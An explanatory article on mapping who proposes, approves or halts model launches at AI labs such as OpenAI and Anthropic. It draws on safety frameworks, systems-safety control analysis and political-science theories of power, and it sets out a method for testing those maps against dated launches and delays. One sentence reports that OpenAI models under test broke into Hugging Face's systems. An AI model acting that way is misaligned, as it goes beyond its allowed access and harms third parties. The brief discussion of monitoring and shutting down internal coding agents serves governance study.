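# Testing maps of who decides at AI labs against their launches and delays

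## What an authority map says about an AI lab

An authority map is an outsider's account of who at an AI developer can propose, advise on, approve, delay or stop the training or release of a model. Researchers, regulators and journalists draw these maps because leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic make those decisions in private. Most of the material comes from safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on dangerous capabilities, the safeguards those capabilities require and who decides. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. A 2025 California law, SB 53, now requires developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework.

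An authority map consists of links, each making a single claim, such as "the advisory group must report before leadership approves a launch". Outsiders can check a link against a company's visible actions, such as launching a model, postponing one or publishing a test report late. They can rarely check a whole map this way, because one launch is relevant to only two or three links.

### The control structure

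The vocabulary for these maps comes from systems safety, a branch of engineering used for decades in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing. Its premise is that accidents often happen because a system is poorly controlled, even when every part works. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to AI developers, and most of the terms come from its glossary.

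A controller is a person, body or outside institution that can act on the development or release of an AI model. A control action is an instruction or constraint that a controller imposes, such as approving a launch or shutting down a running copy of a model. Feedback is the information that flows back to the controller. The controller uses it to build a process model, which is an internal picture of the state of the thing it controls. The controllers, control actions and feedback together make up the control structure.

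Many failures in such a structure start with outdated information. Carlucci and colleagues describe a safety team that can shut down an AI coding agent inside the company but gives the order too late, after the agent has produced harmful output. The company's decision procedure may have taken too long, or the warning may have sat in a queue. In either case, nobody broke a rule and no component failed. A launch can go wrong in the same way if the test results reach the person who approves it a week after the release date.

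An authority map arranges controllers in levels. At a typical developer, the board of directors is above the chief executive, who is above the research and product teams that train and ship the model. A safety officer or advisory committee works somewhere between them, and governments act from outside. Control actions run down the levels and feedback runs up, so everyone in the middle controls others and is also controlled. For example, a chief executive can order a product team to hold a launch, and the board can overrule the chief executive.

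Systems-safety analysts look for four ways a control action becomes dangerous: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time, or ends it too soon or too late. A board with the power to halt a launch could fail to use it, block a harmless or useful model, act only after release, or lift the halt before the engineers have fixed the problem. An outsider's map has to show who holds that power and when they learn enough to use it.

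### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the right to make decisions under a document's terms, while effective authority is the power to determine what actually happens. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew this distinction in a 1997 paper, where they called the second kind "real" authority. They linked the gap between the two to information, because a superior who knows less than a subordinate tends to approve whatever the subordinate proposes.

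Suppose a lab's advisory committee makes recommendations to the chief executive, who makes the decisions and has accepted every recommendation for three years. The committee may in effect be deciding, because the chief executive has no time to re-examine its tests. Or it may have learned to recommend only what the chief executive will accept. The written procedure and a smooth launch would look the same in both cases.

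People low in the organisation can also hold effective authority. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In an October 2024 entry, the company admitted that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after the interval set by the policy ended, and explained that the extra time let its teams run better tests. It did not name who decided that better tests justified missing the deadline. The matter was small, but an evaluation team that can take three more days can also delay anything that depends on its results.

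Five roles cover most of what these documents assign:

- To propose is to put a launch, a safeguard or a rule change on the agenda.
- To advise is to give a view that the decider hears and may disregard.
- To approve is to take the decision without which the launch does not go ahead.
- To stop is to delay or end a launch or training run even when others want to go ahead. This power is halt authority.
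- To be informed is to receive reports without a vote.

A body that must approve a launch can also stop it by withholding approval. However, a board may have the right to overrule a launch without having to approve it first. A body that only receives reports cannot have held a launch back if the first report arrived after release.

Company documents blur these roles with words like "oversee" and "review", so the mapper has to ask whether the overseer can demand records, overturn a decision or only read about it.

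### OpenAI's published roles

The map of OpenAI starts with the appendix on decision-making in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The advisers are the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders. For each launch the framework covers, the group reviews the test results and planned safeguards, then gives leadership "recommendations on potential next steps and any applicable risks", with its reasons. It can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest others.

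Approval is up to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or a person the CEO designates, who is responsible for "making all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". When OpenAI announced this version, it wrote, "Their guidance goes to OpenAI Leadership for final decisions".

The appendix lets leadership launch a model without the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG's) review. Leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation", and the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. On paper, the group has no authority to halt a launch. If it has any in practice, that authority must come from something other than the appendix, perhaps its members' standing or the embarrassment of overruling them.

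The group does decide one question outright, making "the final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This power gets little attention, but a model outside the framework never goes through the procedure in the appendix.

The board sits above the CEO. It "may reverse a decision" and order a different course, which makes it the first body in the map with formal authority to stop a launch the CEO wants. Its Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from leadership, but much of what reaches the committee may reach it after the fact. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI promised to take its review of the incident to the committee and the advisory group once it was finished.

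If a model reaches the Critical level, the higher of two danger thresholds, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't specify who gives that order, so the decision falls to leadership by default. OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, for cybersecurity, in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026.

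On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second governance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for the company's own approach, so the new document refers readers back to the April 2025 appendix for deployment governance. It does add a controller, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides OpenAI's models in the EU. They "exercise systemic risk oversight under this Framework for EU purposes". When the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but OpenAI does not specify who approves it.

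The newer document places the Safety and Security Committee under the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit. OpenAI Group PBC, the business, also has a board, and Bret Taylor chairs both, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The April 2025 appendix refers only to "the Board", so which board could reverse a launch today is a matter of interpretation. The question may seldom arise while the boards share a chair, but it would matter a good deal if they disagreed.

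These roles may soon change. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) both reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version appears to be the latest published text that assigns the roles. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, gives some indication of current practice. A model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from internal use to public release, and the company's determinations "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group". That is weaker than the older duty to review each covered deployment. It could be loose wording, since the post covers research stages where the group never had a fixed role, or it could mean that the group now has a smaller role. A careful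 map would include both readings until an event or a new framework shows which is right.

The advisory group's feedback is uncertain too. It relies on two documents for each model, one on capabilities and one on safeguards, and the framework does not specify who writes them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records the company's reply that the team remains, while The Next Web reported the dissolution as fact. If the Financial Times was right, the people who supplied the group's information changed without any change to the appendix.

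### Anthropic's published roles

The four main controllers on Anthropic's map are the chief executive, the board, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy), and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a group of outside trustees who can elect some of the company's directors).

Anthropic has revised its policy often, so a map has to match the version in force on the day of the event. Under version 2.2, which applied from 14 May 2025 until 24 February 2026, staff sent their report on a model's capabilities to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Those two made the final decision on whether the model stayed below a danger threshold, and they settled questions about its deployment. Anthropic had two named approvers, while OpenAI has one. Read literally, a joint decision gives each Anthropic approver a veto, which would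 give the Responsible Scaling Officer more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. Whether an officer who works for the chief executive would use that veto against him is a question about effective authority.

Version 3.0 replaced this text with what Anthropic called "a comprehensive rewrite", so a mapper cannot assume that the old roles still apply. Carlucci and colleagues, who worked from version 3.0, list the Responsible Scaling Officer, board oversight and the Trust among its governance structures, but their short list does not include the chief executive. It is reasonable to infer from the earlier versions that he has shared in launch decisions since February 2026, but this link is less certain than the others.

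The Trust gained new powers in version 3.2, effective 29 April 2026. It may now request external review of Risk Reports, the documents in which Anthropic quantifies the risk from its deployed models, and it has "the power to approve our selection of external reviewers". That approval covers who checks the company's work, not whether a model launches. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly, which puts it in the informed role with a guarantee it did not have in that form before. Nothing in Anthropic's description of the change lets the Trust block a model, so a map that gave it halt authority because of version 3.2 would claim too much. Its strongest power is still electing directors, which is slow.

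It is hard to tell who at Anthropic has the authority to halt development. In version 3.1 of its policy, effective 2 April 2026, the company clarified that "we remain free to take measures such as pausing the development" even where the policy does not require it. An outsider can't tell from this wording whether the Responsible Scaling Officer could order a pause alone, or whether the board could impose one on a reluctant chief executive. Version 3.3, which followed on 26 May 2026, revised a weapons threshold, introduced a new approach to updates on individual models and changed some terminology. None of these changes concerned who decides.

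### A generic lab rebuilt from public documents

OpenAI and Anthropic each leave some powers without an owner, and Carlucci and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked for it systematically. Their June 2026 paper describes how a generic AI company claims to run its internal use of AI coding agents. They based this description on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on risk reports and model cards (the documents that developers publish on a model's tests and risks), and on enacted law. They then applied Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method engineers use to examine a system's concept before building it.

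For every control relationship they recorded a controller, a control action, a controlled process and a feedback channel, and they marked each element as stated explicitly, stated implicitly or absent. They did not fill gaps with guesses. The result has 21 rows and about 50 points where the published account is incomplete or inconsistent. (They then graded the resulting requirements against outside evidence such as whistleblower accounts.)

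The record is fairly dense near the machinery. Developers describe sandboxes, code review and monitoring in detail, down to a delay of about 30 minutes before a human looks at a flagged session. It thins out toward the top. Six of the 21 rows concern policy, risk and deployment decisions, and four of those six have no named executor:

| Control action | Named controller | Stated feedback |
|---|---|---|
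| Maintain the policy on what the model may access | none | none |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and write the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires | none | none |
| Pause, restrict or reroute the use of a model | none | none |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | none | the incident itself |
| Make scaling decisions | executive-level safety officer | none |
| Authorise temporary internal deployment before a full audit | executive-level safety officer | none |

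The feedback column may be a bigger problem for a mapper than the controller column. Even where the documents identify who decides, they do not show what that person sees before deciding, so an outsider cannot tell whether an approval was informed or just a formality.

Carlucci and colleagues emphasise that the safety officer can widen deployment, by letting staff use a model before the audit is complete, but no named controller has the matching power to narrow it. In their row on scaling decisions, however, the same officer can "authorise or restrict" capability levels and deployment scope, which sounds like a power to narrow. The finding holds up best for a model already in use, where no one is assigned the power to pause or restrict it, and is weaker for decisions before launch.

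The composite also hides differences between companies. The underlying documents mention boards and advisory committees, but neither has its own row among the fifteen controllers. OpenAI's board can reverse a deployment decision, which is a named power to narrow. The asymmetry therefore describes the combined published record and may not hold for a given company. The researchers caution that a decision with no public owner may have an undisclosed one, and that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly produce a different structure. They also used a language model to help parse the source material and reviewed its work manually.

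### The two maps as links

The links below use the labels of Carlucci and colleagues. A link is "explicit" if a company document expressly assigns the role, "implicit" if the role follows from what the document does assign, and "absent" if the power has no named holder.

OpenAI, from the April 2025 framework and the documents of 2026:

1. The Safety Advisory Group reviews each covered launch and sends leadership a recommendation (explicit, though the wording of November 2026 is weaker).
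2. The recommendation does not bind, and leadership can decide without the group (explicit).
3. The CEO or a person the CEO designates makes the go/no-go decision (explicit).
4. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a borderline model (explicit).
5. The Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but launches do not need its approval (explicit on review, implicit on approval).
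6. The board can reverse leadership's decision (explicit, with doubt over which of two boards).
7. Development of a Critical model halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards (explicit rule, executor absent).
8. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next (explicit since November 2026, reviewer absent).
9. The directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee systemic risk for the EU and do not decide launches (explicit on oversight, implicit on launches).

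Anthropic, with dates because the policy changed:

1. Until 24 February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decided on capability thresholds and deployment (explicit).
2. Since then, the same two people have continued to approve launches (implicit, and the least certain link in this map).
3. Until 24 February 2026, the Responsible Scaling Officer could block a launch by withholding agreement (implicit).
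4. The board oversees the policy and does not approve individual launches (explicit on oversight, implicit on launches).
5. Since 29 April 2026, the Trust has received regular briefings and can request external review of Risk Reports (explicit).
6. Since 29 April 2026, the Trust has approved the choice of external reviewers (explicit).
7. The Trust cannot stop a launch directly (implicit).
8. Anthropic can pause development whenever it sees fit (explicit, executor absent).

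## Writing predictions that an event could contradict

A mapper can turn each link in an authority map into a prediction, but only by writing it down before looking at the events, because almost any event can be made to fit almost any map afterwards. Suppose a lab postpones a model by three weeks. Someone who thinks its safety committee is powerful will attribute the delay to the committee, while someone who thinks the committee has little power will blame a shortage of servers. The delay changes neither person's mind, because neither had named an event that would prove them wrong.

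These two people hold rival maps, which are authority maps that fit the same documents but differ on who decides. Rival maps are common because the documents leave so much open. For example, OpenAI's framework lets leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group. Two readers who accept that rule can still disagree about whether leadership would ever use it.

### Three entries for each link

For each link, the mapper writes down what outsiders must see if it holds, what they must not see, and what a rival map predicts. OpenAI's first link is that the Safety Advisory Group reviews each covered launch and sends leadership a recommendation. Its entries could read:

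- Outsiders must see a public record, for every covered launch, of a review that the group finished before release.
- Outsiders must not see a covered launch that the group never reviewed, or reviewed only after release.
- The rival map, in which the group reviews only what leadership chooses to send it, predicts that some covered launches will have a late review or none.

For these entries, the mapper also has to name the document where the record should appear and say how long to wait before treating it as missing. If OpenAI doesn't normally publish the date of a review, a model card without one doesn't contradict the prediction. The entry should name the version of the framework in force, since a launch can't contradict a rule the company had already replaced.

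One event can contradict a link that contains "must", such as "the group must report before leadership approves a launch". Launches that follow this rule make the link more credible but can't prove it. A single launch against the group's advice would confirm a link that contains "can", such as "leadership can overrule the group", but a hundred launches in line with the advice wouldn't contradict it.

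Most of the powers in the published frameworks are "can" links, because the documents describe formal authority. To test effective authority, the mapper has to rewrite them as claims about what happens. For example, "leadership can decide without the group" becomes "when the group objects, leadership sometimes launches anyway". The competing claim is "when the group objects, the launch waits". Both claims are consistent with the framework, but only one can be true.

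### Three maps of one advisory body

Suppose the role of a lab's safety advisory body is in dispute. Under the binding map, a launch can't go ahead without the body's consent. Under the advisory map, the body reports before the launch, and leadership may accept or reject its advice. Under the ratifying map, leadership makes the decision and the body reviews it only after release.

The table compares these maps with five events. A recorded objection is one that the body formally made before the planned launch, according to a reliable document or account. "Fits" means the event is consistent with the map, and a dagger marks each cell where at least one rival map has the same result.

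| Event | Binding map | Advisory map | Ratifying map | Maps that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, with no reason given | Fits † (the body withheld consent) | Fits † (leadership took the advice) | Fits † (leadership had its own reasons) | All three |
| Launch on schedule | Fits † (the body consented) | Fits † (leadership heard the advice and went ahead) | Fits † (the review comes later) | All three |
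| Model card published after launch | Fits † (the body saw a draft) | Fits † (the body saw a draft) | Fits † (the review was late too) | All three |
| Recorded objection, then launch | Ruled out † | Fits (leadership overruled the body) | Ruled out † (no review before release) | Advisory |
| Recorded objection, then delay | Fits † (the body withheld consent) | Fits † (leadership took the advice) | Ruled out (no review before release) | Binding and advisory |

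The top three rows show observational equivalence, where rival maps predict the same visible event, so seeing the event doesn't help distinguish between them. These are also the events that outsiders see most often. A late model card is probably somewhat more common under the ratifying map, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more common, but a late card alone doesn't rule out any of the maps. A card that dated the body's first review to after release would contradict both the binding map and the advisory map.

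Even if a delay follows every objection a body makes, that record can't by itself show that the body has a veto. The record would look the same if the body only advised and leadership always took its advice. To tell the two apart, an outsider also needs to know whether leadership wanted to launch on the original date and couldn't.

The ratifying column depends on a strict definition that excludes informal objections. In a real company, members of the body might hear about a launch early and object, without any power to affect it. If the definition allows for that, an objection followed by a launch also fits the ratifying map, and the fourth row no longer singles out the advisory map. Either definition is reasonable, but the mapper has to choose one before seeing the event.

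Anthropic's documents give the binding map some support, because the policy in force until 24 February 2026 can be read as giving the Responsible Scaling Officer a veto. A recorded objection from the officer during that period, followed by a launch, would contradict the link. OpenAI's framework rules out a formal veto for the Safety Advisory Group, so the binding map there can only be a claim about effective authority.

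### Why only disagreement counts

Political scientists faced this problem in the 1950s, when they argued over who ran American cities and the country. The sociologists Floyd Hunter and C. Wright Mills had concluded that small elites held power, Hunter in Atlanta and Mills nationally. In a 1958 article, *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, the political scientist Robert Dahl objected that neither had tested the claim against specific decisions. He argued that a proper test needs a clearly defined group and a fair sample of important decisions on which that group disagreed with other groups, since decisions on which everyone agrees don't show who has power. The group counts as a ruling elite if it regularly gets its way in those disagreements.

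Dahl applied the approach in New Haven, Connecticut, and reported in 1961 that different groups prevailed on different issues. For an AI lab, his test means collecting the launches on which the safety body and leadership disagreed and counting how often each got its way. One win isn't enough, since leadership might give way because a launch wasn't important to it. Dahl also wanted comparisons across a range of issues. An advisory body might regularly win arguments about safeguards and lose arguments about dates, so the mapper should write a separate link for each.

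A delay after an objection can still mislead about who has power. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz give the example of an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt, and the man halts. If the man is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, he would have stopped for an unarmed one too, so his halting doesn't show that the sentry had power over him. For Bachrach and Baratz, a power relationship requires a conflict over what to do, compliance by one side, and a fear of sanctions that explains the compliance.

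A chief executive who postpones a launch after reading an advisory group's objection may simply agree that the model isn't ready. The delay would then show that the group's advice reached and persuaded him, but not that the group had the authority to halt the launch.

Dahl's test is hard to apply in practice because outsiders rarely know who wanted what. The sociologist G. William Domhoff argued in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research* (2007) that an outsider can seldom judge with confidence who won a decision without archives or later revelations from participants or whistleblowers. Politicians also take credit for outcomes and blur their own part in them. Domhoff belongs to the tradition that Dahl was attacking, but his own work on New Haven supports this point. He studied the city again using documents that Dahl hadn't been able to see, new interviews and Dahl's original interviews,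 which Dahl shared with him in 1975, and concluded that land-based business interests dominated the city after all. Papers from the mayor and his main aide, which became available around 2000, then showed that Yale University had played a larger part in obtaining federal funds than Domhoff had thought.

Domhoff's remedy was to use several indicators of power together: who benefits, who holds the key positions, who wins, and whom informed people consider powerful. Each has weaknesses. Pluralists such as Dahl pointed out that people in key positions may be figureheads, which is a real possibility for any safety committee. The indicators other than who wins can still help a mapper choose which rival maps to test, but they can't replace evidence from a decision on which the two sides disagreed.

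### Reading a lack of conflict

Recorded objections are rare, so a mapper usually has to interpret a safety body that has never visibly objected to anything. The body may have no influence, or it may have so much that nobody proposes a launch it would reject.

People adjust what they ask for to what they expect others to accept, which the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the "rule of anticipated reactions". In Bachrach and Baratz's example, a president sends Congress only the bills that a majority will like, and Congress passes all of them. The president's perfect record isn't evidence of power over Congress, because the president chose the bills to suit Congress.

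The same thing can happen at a lab in either direction. An advisory group that recommends only what the chief executive will accept will have every recommendation accepted without deciding anything. If product teams hold back a model until they are sure the group will approve it, the group has real power even though it never objects. Bachrach and Baratz add that people can misjudge each other. A team might delay a model to avoid an objection the group would never have made, and the delay would then be evidence of what the team believed about the group, not of what the group would do.

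Power can also keep matters from reaching a decision at all. In a 1962 article, *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz argued that Dahl's approach misses this kind of power. They later called it "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by shaping the values, procedures and institutions around them. The encyclopedia entry *Nondecision Making* describes one version, in which a weaker party chooses not to make a demand because it fears the response.

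At OpenAI, the most obvious place for this is the decision about whether the framework covers a model. If a product team treats a model as clearly outside the framework, there is no objection to record, and a list of reviewed launches would look orderly. The mapper also needs a list of models released without review, with any reasons OpenAI gave for not reviewing them.

The political scientist Geoffrey Debnam argued in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that the idea of a nondecision had never become a useful analytic tool and that ordinary analysis of decisions could serve the same purpose. He also thought the term confuses covert control with a general bias in the system that nobody is directing. His objection is a reason for a mapper to name a specific decision that an outsider can look for, such as "On this date, the lab classed this model as outside its framework," instead of making an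 untestable claim like "Safety concerns never get onto the agenda at this lab."

The clearest attempt to tell a powerful but quiet overseer from an absent one came from a study of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Barry Weingast and Mark Moran pointed out that Congress would seldom hold hearings on regulatory agencies, and would pay little attention to their budgets and appointments, even if it controlled them effectively. Many observers in the 1970s had taken this inattention as evidence that the agencies ran themselves. But if Congress rewards obedient agencies through their budgets and keeps hearings as a "club behind the door", it will rarely need to use the club when the threat is effective.

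Weingast and Moran looked at changes in what the overseers wanted, because the two theories made different predictions about their effect. If the Senate subcommittee responsible for the FTC controlled it, the FTC's choices should follow the subcommittee's preferences even when no hearings took place, but not if the FTC was independent. They measured those preferences with the ratings that a liberal campaign group, Americans for Democratic Action, gave to senators. The ratings alone predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters.

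They then compared the ratings with the mix of cases that the FTC brought between 1964 and 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, a larger share of cases came under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share came under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law protecting small businesses. Weingast and Moran concluded that the subcommittee had substantial and regular influence. Their journal article *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983) develops the full test, which compares a model of independent agencies with one in which Congress controls their decisions.

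Weingast and Moran also offer a different explanation of the conflict of 1979, when senators attacked the FTC in hearings and Congress went on to restrict its powers. On their reading, the agency was still carrying out the old subcommittee's wishes when the new one arrived. The subcommittee had turned over almost completely after the 1976 election, and only two of its six members in 1977 had served on it before. Its average liberal rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. The press treated the hearings as Congress finally catching up with a runaway agency, but Weingast and Moran attributed them to a change of overseer rather than a long absence of oversight.

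Terry Moe, another political scientist, disagreed in a 1987 article. According to student notes on Moe's argument, he objected that this kind of theory assumes control and then illustrates how it might work, which shows that control is possible but not that anyone should expect it. He also thought the theory focused too much on Congress when other institutions influence agencies too, and he criticized the evidence from the FTC studies. The objection about other institutions matters most for mapping who decides at a lab, because an overseer and an agency can move in the same direction when both are responding to something else.

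A mapper can still usefully borrow this design by listing future changes in who sits on a safety body and predicting what will follow. If the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic has effective authority, a successor with noticeably different views should change how the company handles its next few launches, whereas a new officer in a ceremonial role should make no difference. But the mapper has no published rating of what each officer wants and few launches to work with, while Weingast and Moran had more than a decade of cases.

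The test is even weaker for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Leadership appoints the group's members, so if leadership changed its mind, that could produce both a new membership and a new approach to launches. The FTC didn't choose the senators who oversaw it, so Moe's objection applies more strongly to OpenAI than to the FTC. A mapper should therefore look for membership changes that leadership didn't make, such as a member's death or resignation, or an appointment by an outside body.

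### Supported, contradicted, untested

After checking the events, the mapper gives each link a verdict. Carlucci and colleagues offer a scheme to start from. When they graded their requirements against outside evidence, they marked each one as evidenced, violated or unknown. The three verdicts for links correspond to theirs, but the first is stricter:

- Supported corresponds to "evidenced". An event occurred that fits the link and that a rival map ruled out.
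- Contradicted corresponds to "violated". An event occurred that the link ruled out.
- Untested corresponds to "unknown". Either no event has occurred on which the link and its rival disagree, or the public record is too thin to say.

Carlucci and colleagues count a requirement as evidenced when the evidence supports it, without asking whether a rival explanation would predict the same evidence. Under that rule, ten punctual launches might count as evidence that a committee approves every release. Under the stricter rule, which does ask about rival explanations, the launches don't test whether the committee approves releases, because all ten would also have been on time if the committee did nothing.

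A mapper who marks a map "supported" should state which rival map it beat. An objection followed by a delay supports the binding map over the ratifying map but does not test the binding map against the advisory map. If the mapper writes only "supported", readers will assume the evidence has established a veto.

The method of Carlucci and colleagues also works in two passes, separating the documents that define the structure from the evidence about whether it works. The first pass uses frameworks, company reports, model cards and laws. The second uses operational research, investigative journalism and whistleblower accounts. This prevents circular reasoning. If a mapper draws a link from a model card that describes an advisory group's review, the same card can't then confirm that link. Public events need the same care, since a model card can be a source for the map while its publication date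 is an event to test the map against. The date can be evidence for a link drawn from a different document.

Carlucci and colleagues also don't change their control structure during the second pass. A mapper should likewise finish checking the events before redrawing anything, because a link that is changed halfway through can be made to fit every event. If the evidence is mixed, with an objection that stopped a launch in March and one that didn't in June, the original link is contradicted. The mapper can then write a new link, perhaps limited to a type of model or a period, and test it on later events.

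An event may contradict a link on the map because the company broke its own rule, even if the mapper read the document correctly. Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 contradicted the claim that it always finishes them within the set interval, although the interval was still in the policy. The verdict concerns what the company did, so the formal rule stays on the map with a note that the company didn't follow it.

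Carlucci and colleagues turn each unknown into a disclosure requirement, a specific thing that a company would have to reveal before outsiders could judge it. An untested link can be turned into questions in the same way. For an advisory body, the questions would be whether it objected to the launch, on what date, and whether leadership wanted to go ahead at the time.

### Links that no event could contradict

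Some links can never earn a verdict because their wording allows everything. The check is to write out the link's row of possible events and look for one that it rules out. If there isn't one, the link may be true, but it makes no prediction. The loose wording is often the company's own, as with "oversee" and "review", and the cure is to add a person, an action and a deadline:

| Loose link | Testable version | Event that would contradict it |
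|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can review launch decisions | The committee receives the test results for every Critical model before release | An account that dates the committee's first briefing to after release |
| Anthropic's board oversees its scaling policy | The board approves each new version of the policy before it takes effect | A new version in force before the board had voted on it |
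| Anthropic can pause development whenever it sees fit | The Responsible Scaling Officer can pause a training run without the chief executive's agreement | A pause ordered by the officer that the chief executive cancelled |

The testable versions are useful because each one could turn out to be wrong, but they claim more than the documents do. The mapper should label them as hypotheses, since the company hasn't promised any of them.

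A link can also escape contradiction when the mapper keeps changing who is supposed to hold the power. Dahl described this in his 1958 article. If a community's visible leaders turn out not to be a ruling elite, a believer can say that a hidden group stands behind them. If that group also fails the test, the believer can propose another behind it, and so on without end. Claims about AI labs can shift in the same way, from the safety committee to the chief executive to the investors. An investor may well have effective authority over a launch, but anyone who adds one to the map after an earlier link has failed should say which launch that investor wanted to change and what outsiders would have seen if the investor had failed.

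## Recording launches, delays and documents by date

The mapper needs a list of events to check these predictions against, preferably built without looking at the map. Postponed launches are easier to remember than punctual ones. Filling in the same fields for every launch corrects for this by giving each one equal space in the list.

### The fields

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Date first promised | The earliest date or period that the lab or a named official gave in public, in the original words |
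| Date of each change | Every later announcement that moved or withdrew the promise |
| Launch date by access tier | A separate date for testers, partners, subscribers, the API (the interface that lets other software use the model) and the general public |
| Model card | The date of first publication and of each revision |
| Framework version in force | The version that applied on launch day |
| Who announced | The company, or the person who spoke for it |
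| Stated reason | The lab's own explanation, quoted |
| Reported reason | Anyone else's explanation, with the outlet's name |
| Source type | The kind of source behind each entry |

The reason a lab gives for a delay and the reasons others report go in separate fields, because the lab cares how the delay looks. If no source gives a reason, the field stays blank, because a mapper who enters a guess may later mistake it for evidence.

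A launch counts as delayed only if it misses a date or period that the lab or a named official had published. A model promised "soon" therefore can't be recorded as delayed, and a lab that never names dates will have no recorded delays.

Labs often open a model to different groups on different days, so a single launch date can mislead. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported that a select group of cybersecurity experts would get the model that week, followed by partners in Google's cyber-defence programme. Google opened it to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), but users needed Google's top subscription or paid API access (Hindustan Times, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon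 is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*).

Two websites that list AI releases give different dates for this launch, each correct for one tier. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) lists 28 October, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists 10 November. The 13 days between them weren't a delay under the rule above, because Google had promised only that wider access would come "as soon as possible".

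The framework field depends on the date a version took effect, which can be earlier than the date outsiders first saw it. Anthropic gave its staff a revised policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March, so employees worked under it for at least three weeks before outsiders could read it.

Version numbers cause mistakes too. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, because Google DeepMind didn't issue version 3.1 of the framework until 17 April. The only date on Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is "February 2026", which doesn't show whether the card came out before or after the launch, and the company may update the card at any time. The mapper therefore needs a saved copy or another source for the day.

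### Ranking the sources

The ranking below runs from the most to the least reliable for establishing what a lab did and when.

1. The lab's own page, such as a launch post, model card or framework.
2. Archived copies and redlines. A redline is a copy of a document with the changes from the previous version marked.
3. A post by a named official, such as a chief executive writing on X.
4. Reports by wire agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press.
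5. Reports that rely on unnamed sources.

The order changes for some fields. An archived copy is better than the live page for checking what a lab promised on launch day, because the lab may have edited the page since. The only source for the reported reason may be unnamed, as with the Financial Times' account of OpenAI's preparedness team. The mapper should then record whether the lab denied the report, confirmed it or gave no answer.

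Redlines save a lot of work, but labs don't always provide them. Anthropic lists redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of the policy but not for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. To find out what happened to the Responsible Scaling Officer's role in February 2026, a mapper has to compare version 3.0 with the previous version by hand.

The date of an official's post can depend on the time zone. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company was postponing a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, it was 11 July 2025 in California and already 12 July in India. The OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists press reports of the delay dated from 12 to 16 July. If a mapper enters 12 July for the post and 11 July for an American news story about it, the story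 appears to predate the post by a day, which could be mistaken for a leak from inside the company. Recording the time zone with each date, and the hour if the source gives one, prevents this error.

### Archives and change trackers

Web archives, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, and change trackers save copies of web pages at intervals. Trackers also compare the copies and send an alert when they differ. Many trackers compute a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the page's contents. Changing one comma produces a different hash, so a new hash shows that the page changed but not whether the change matters.

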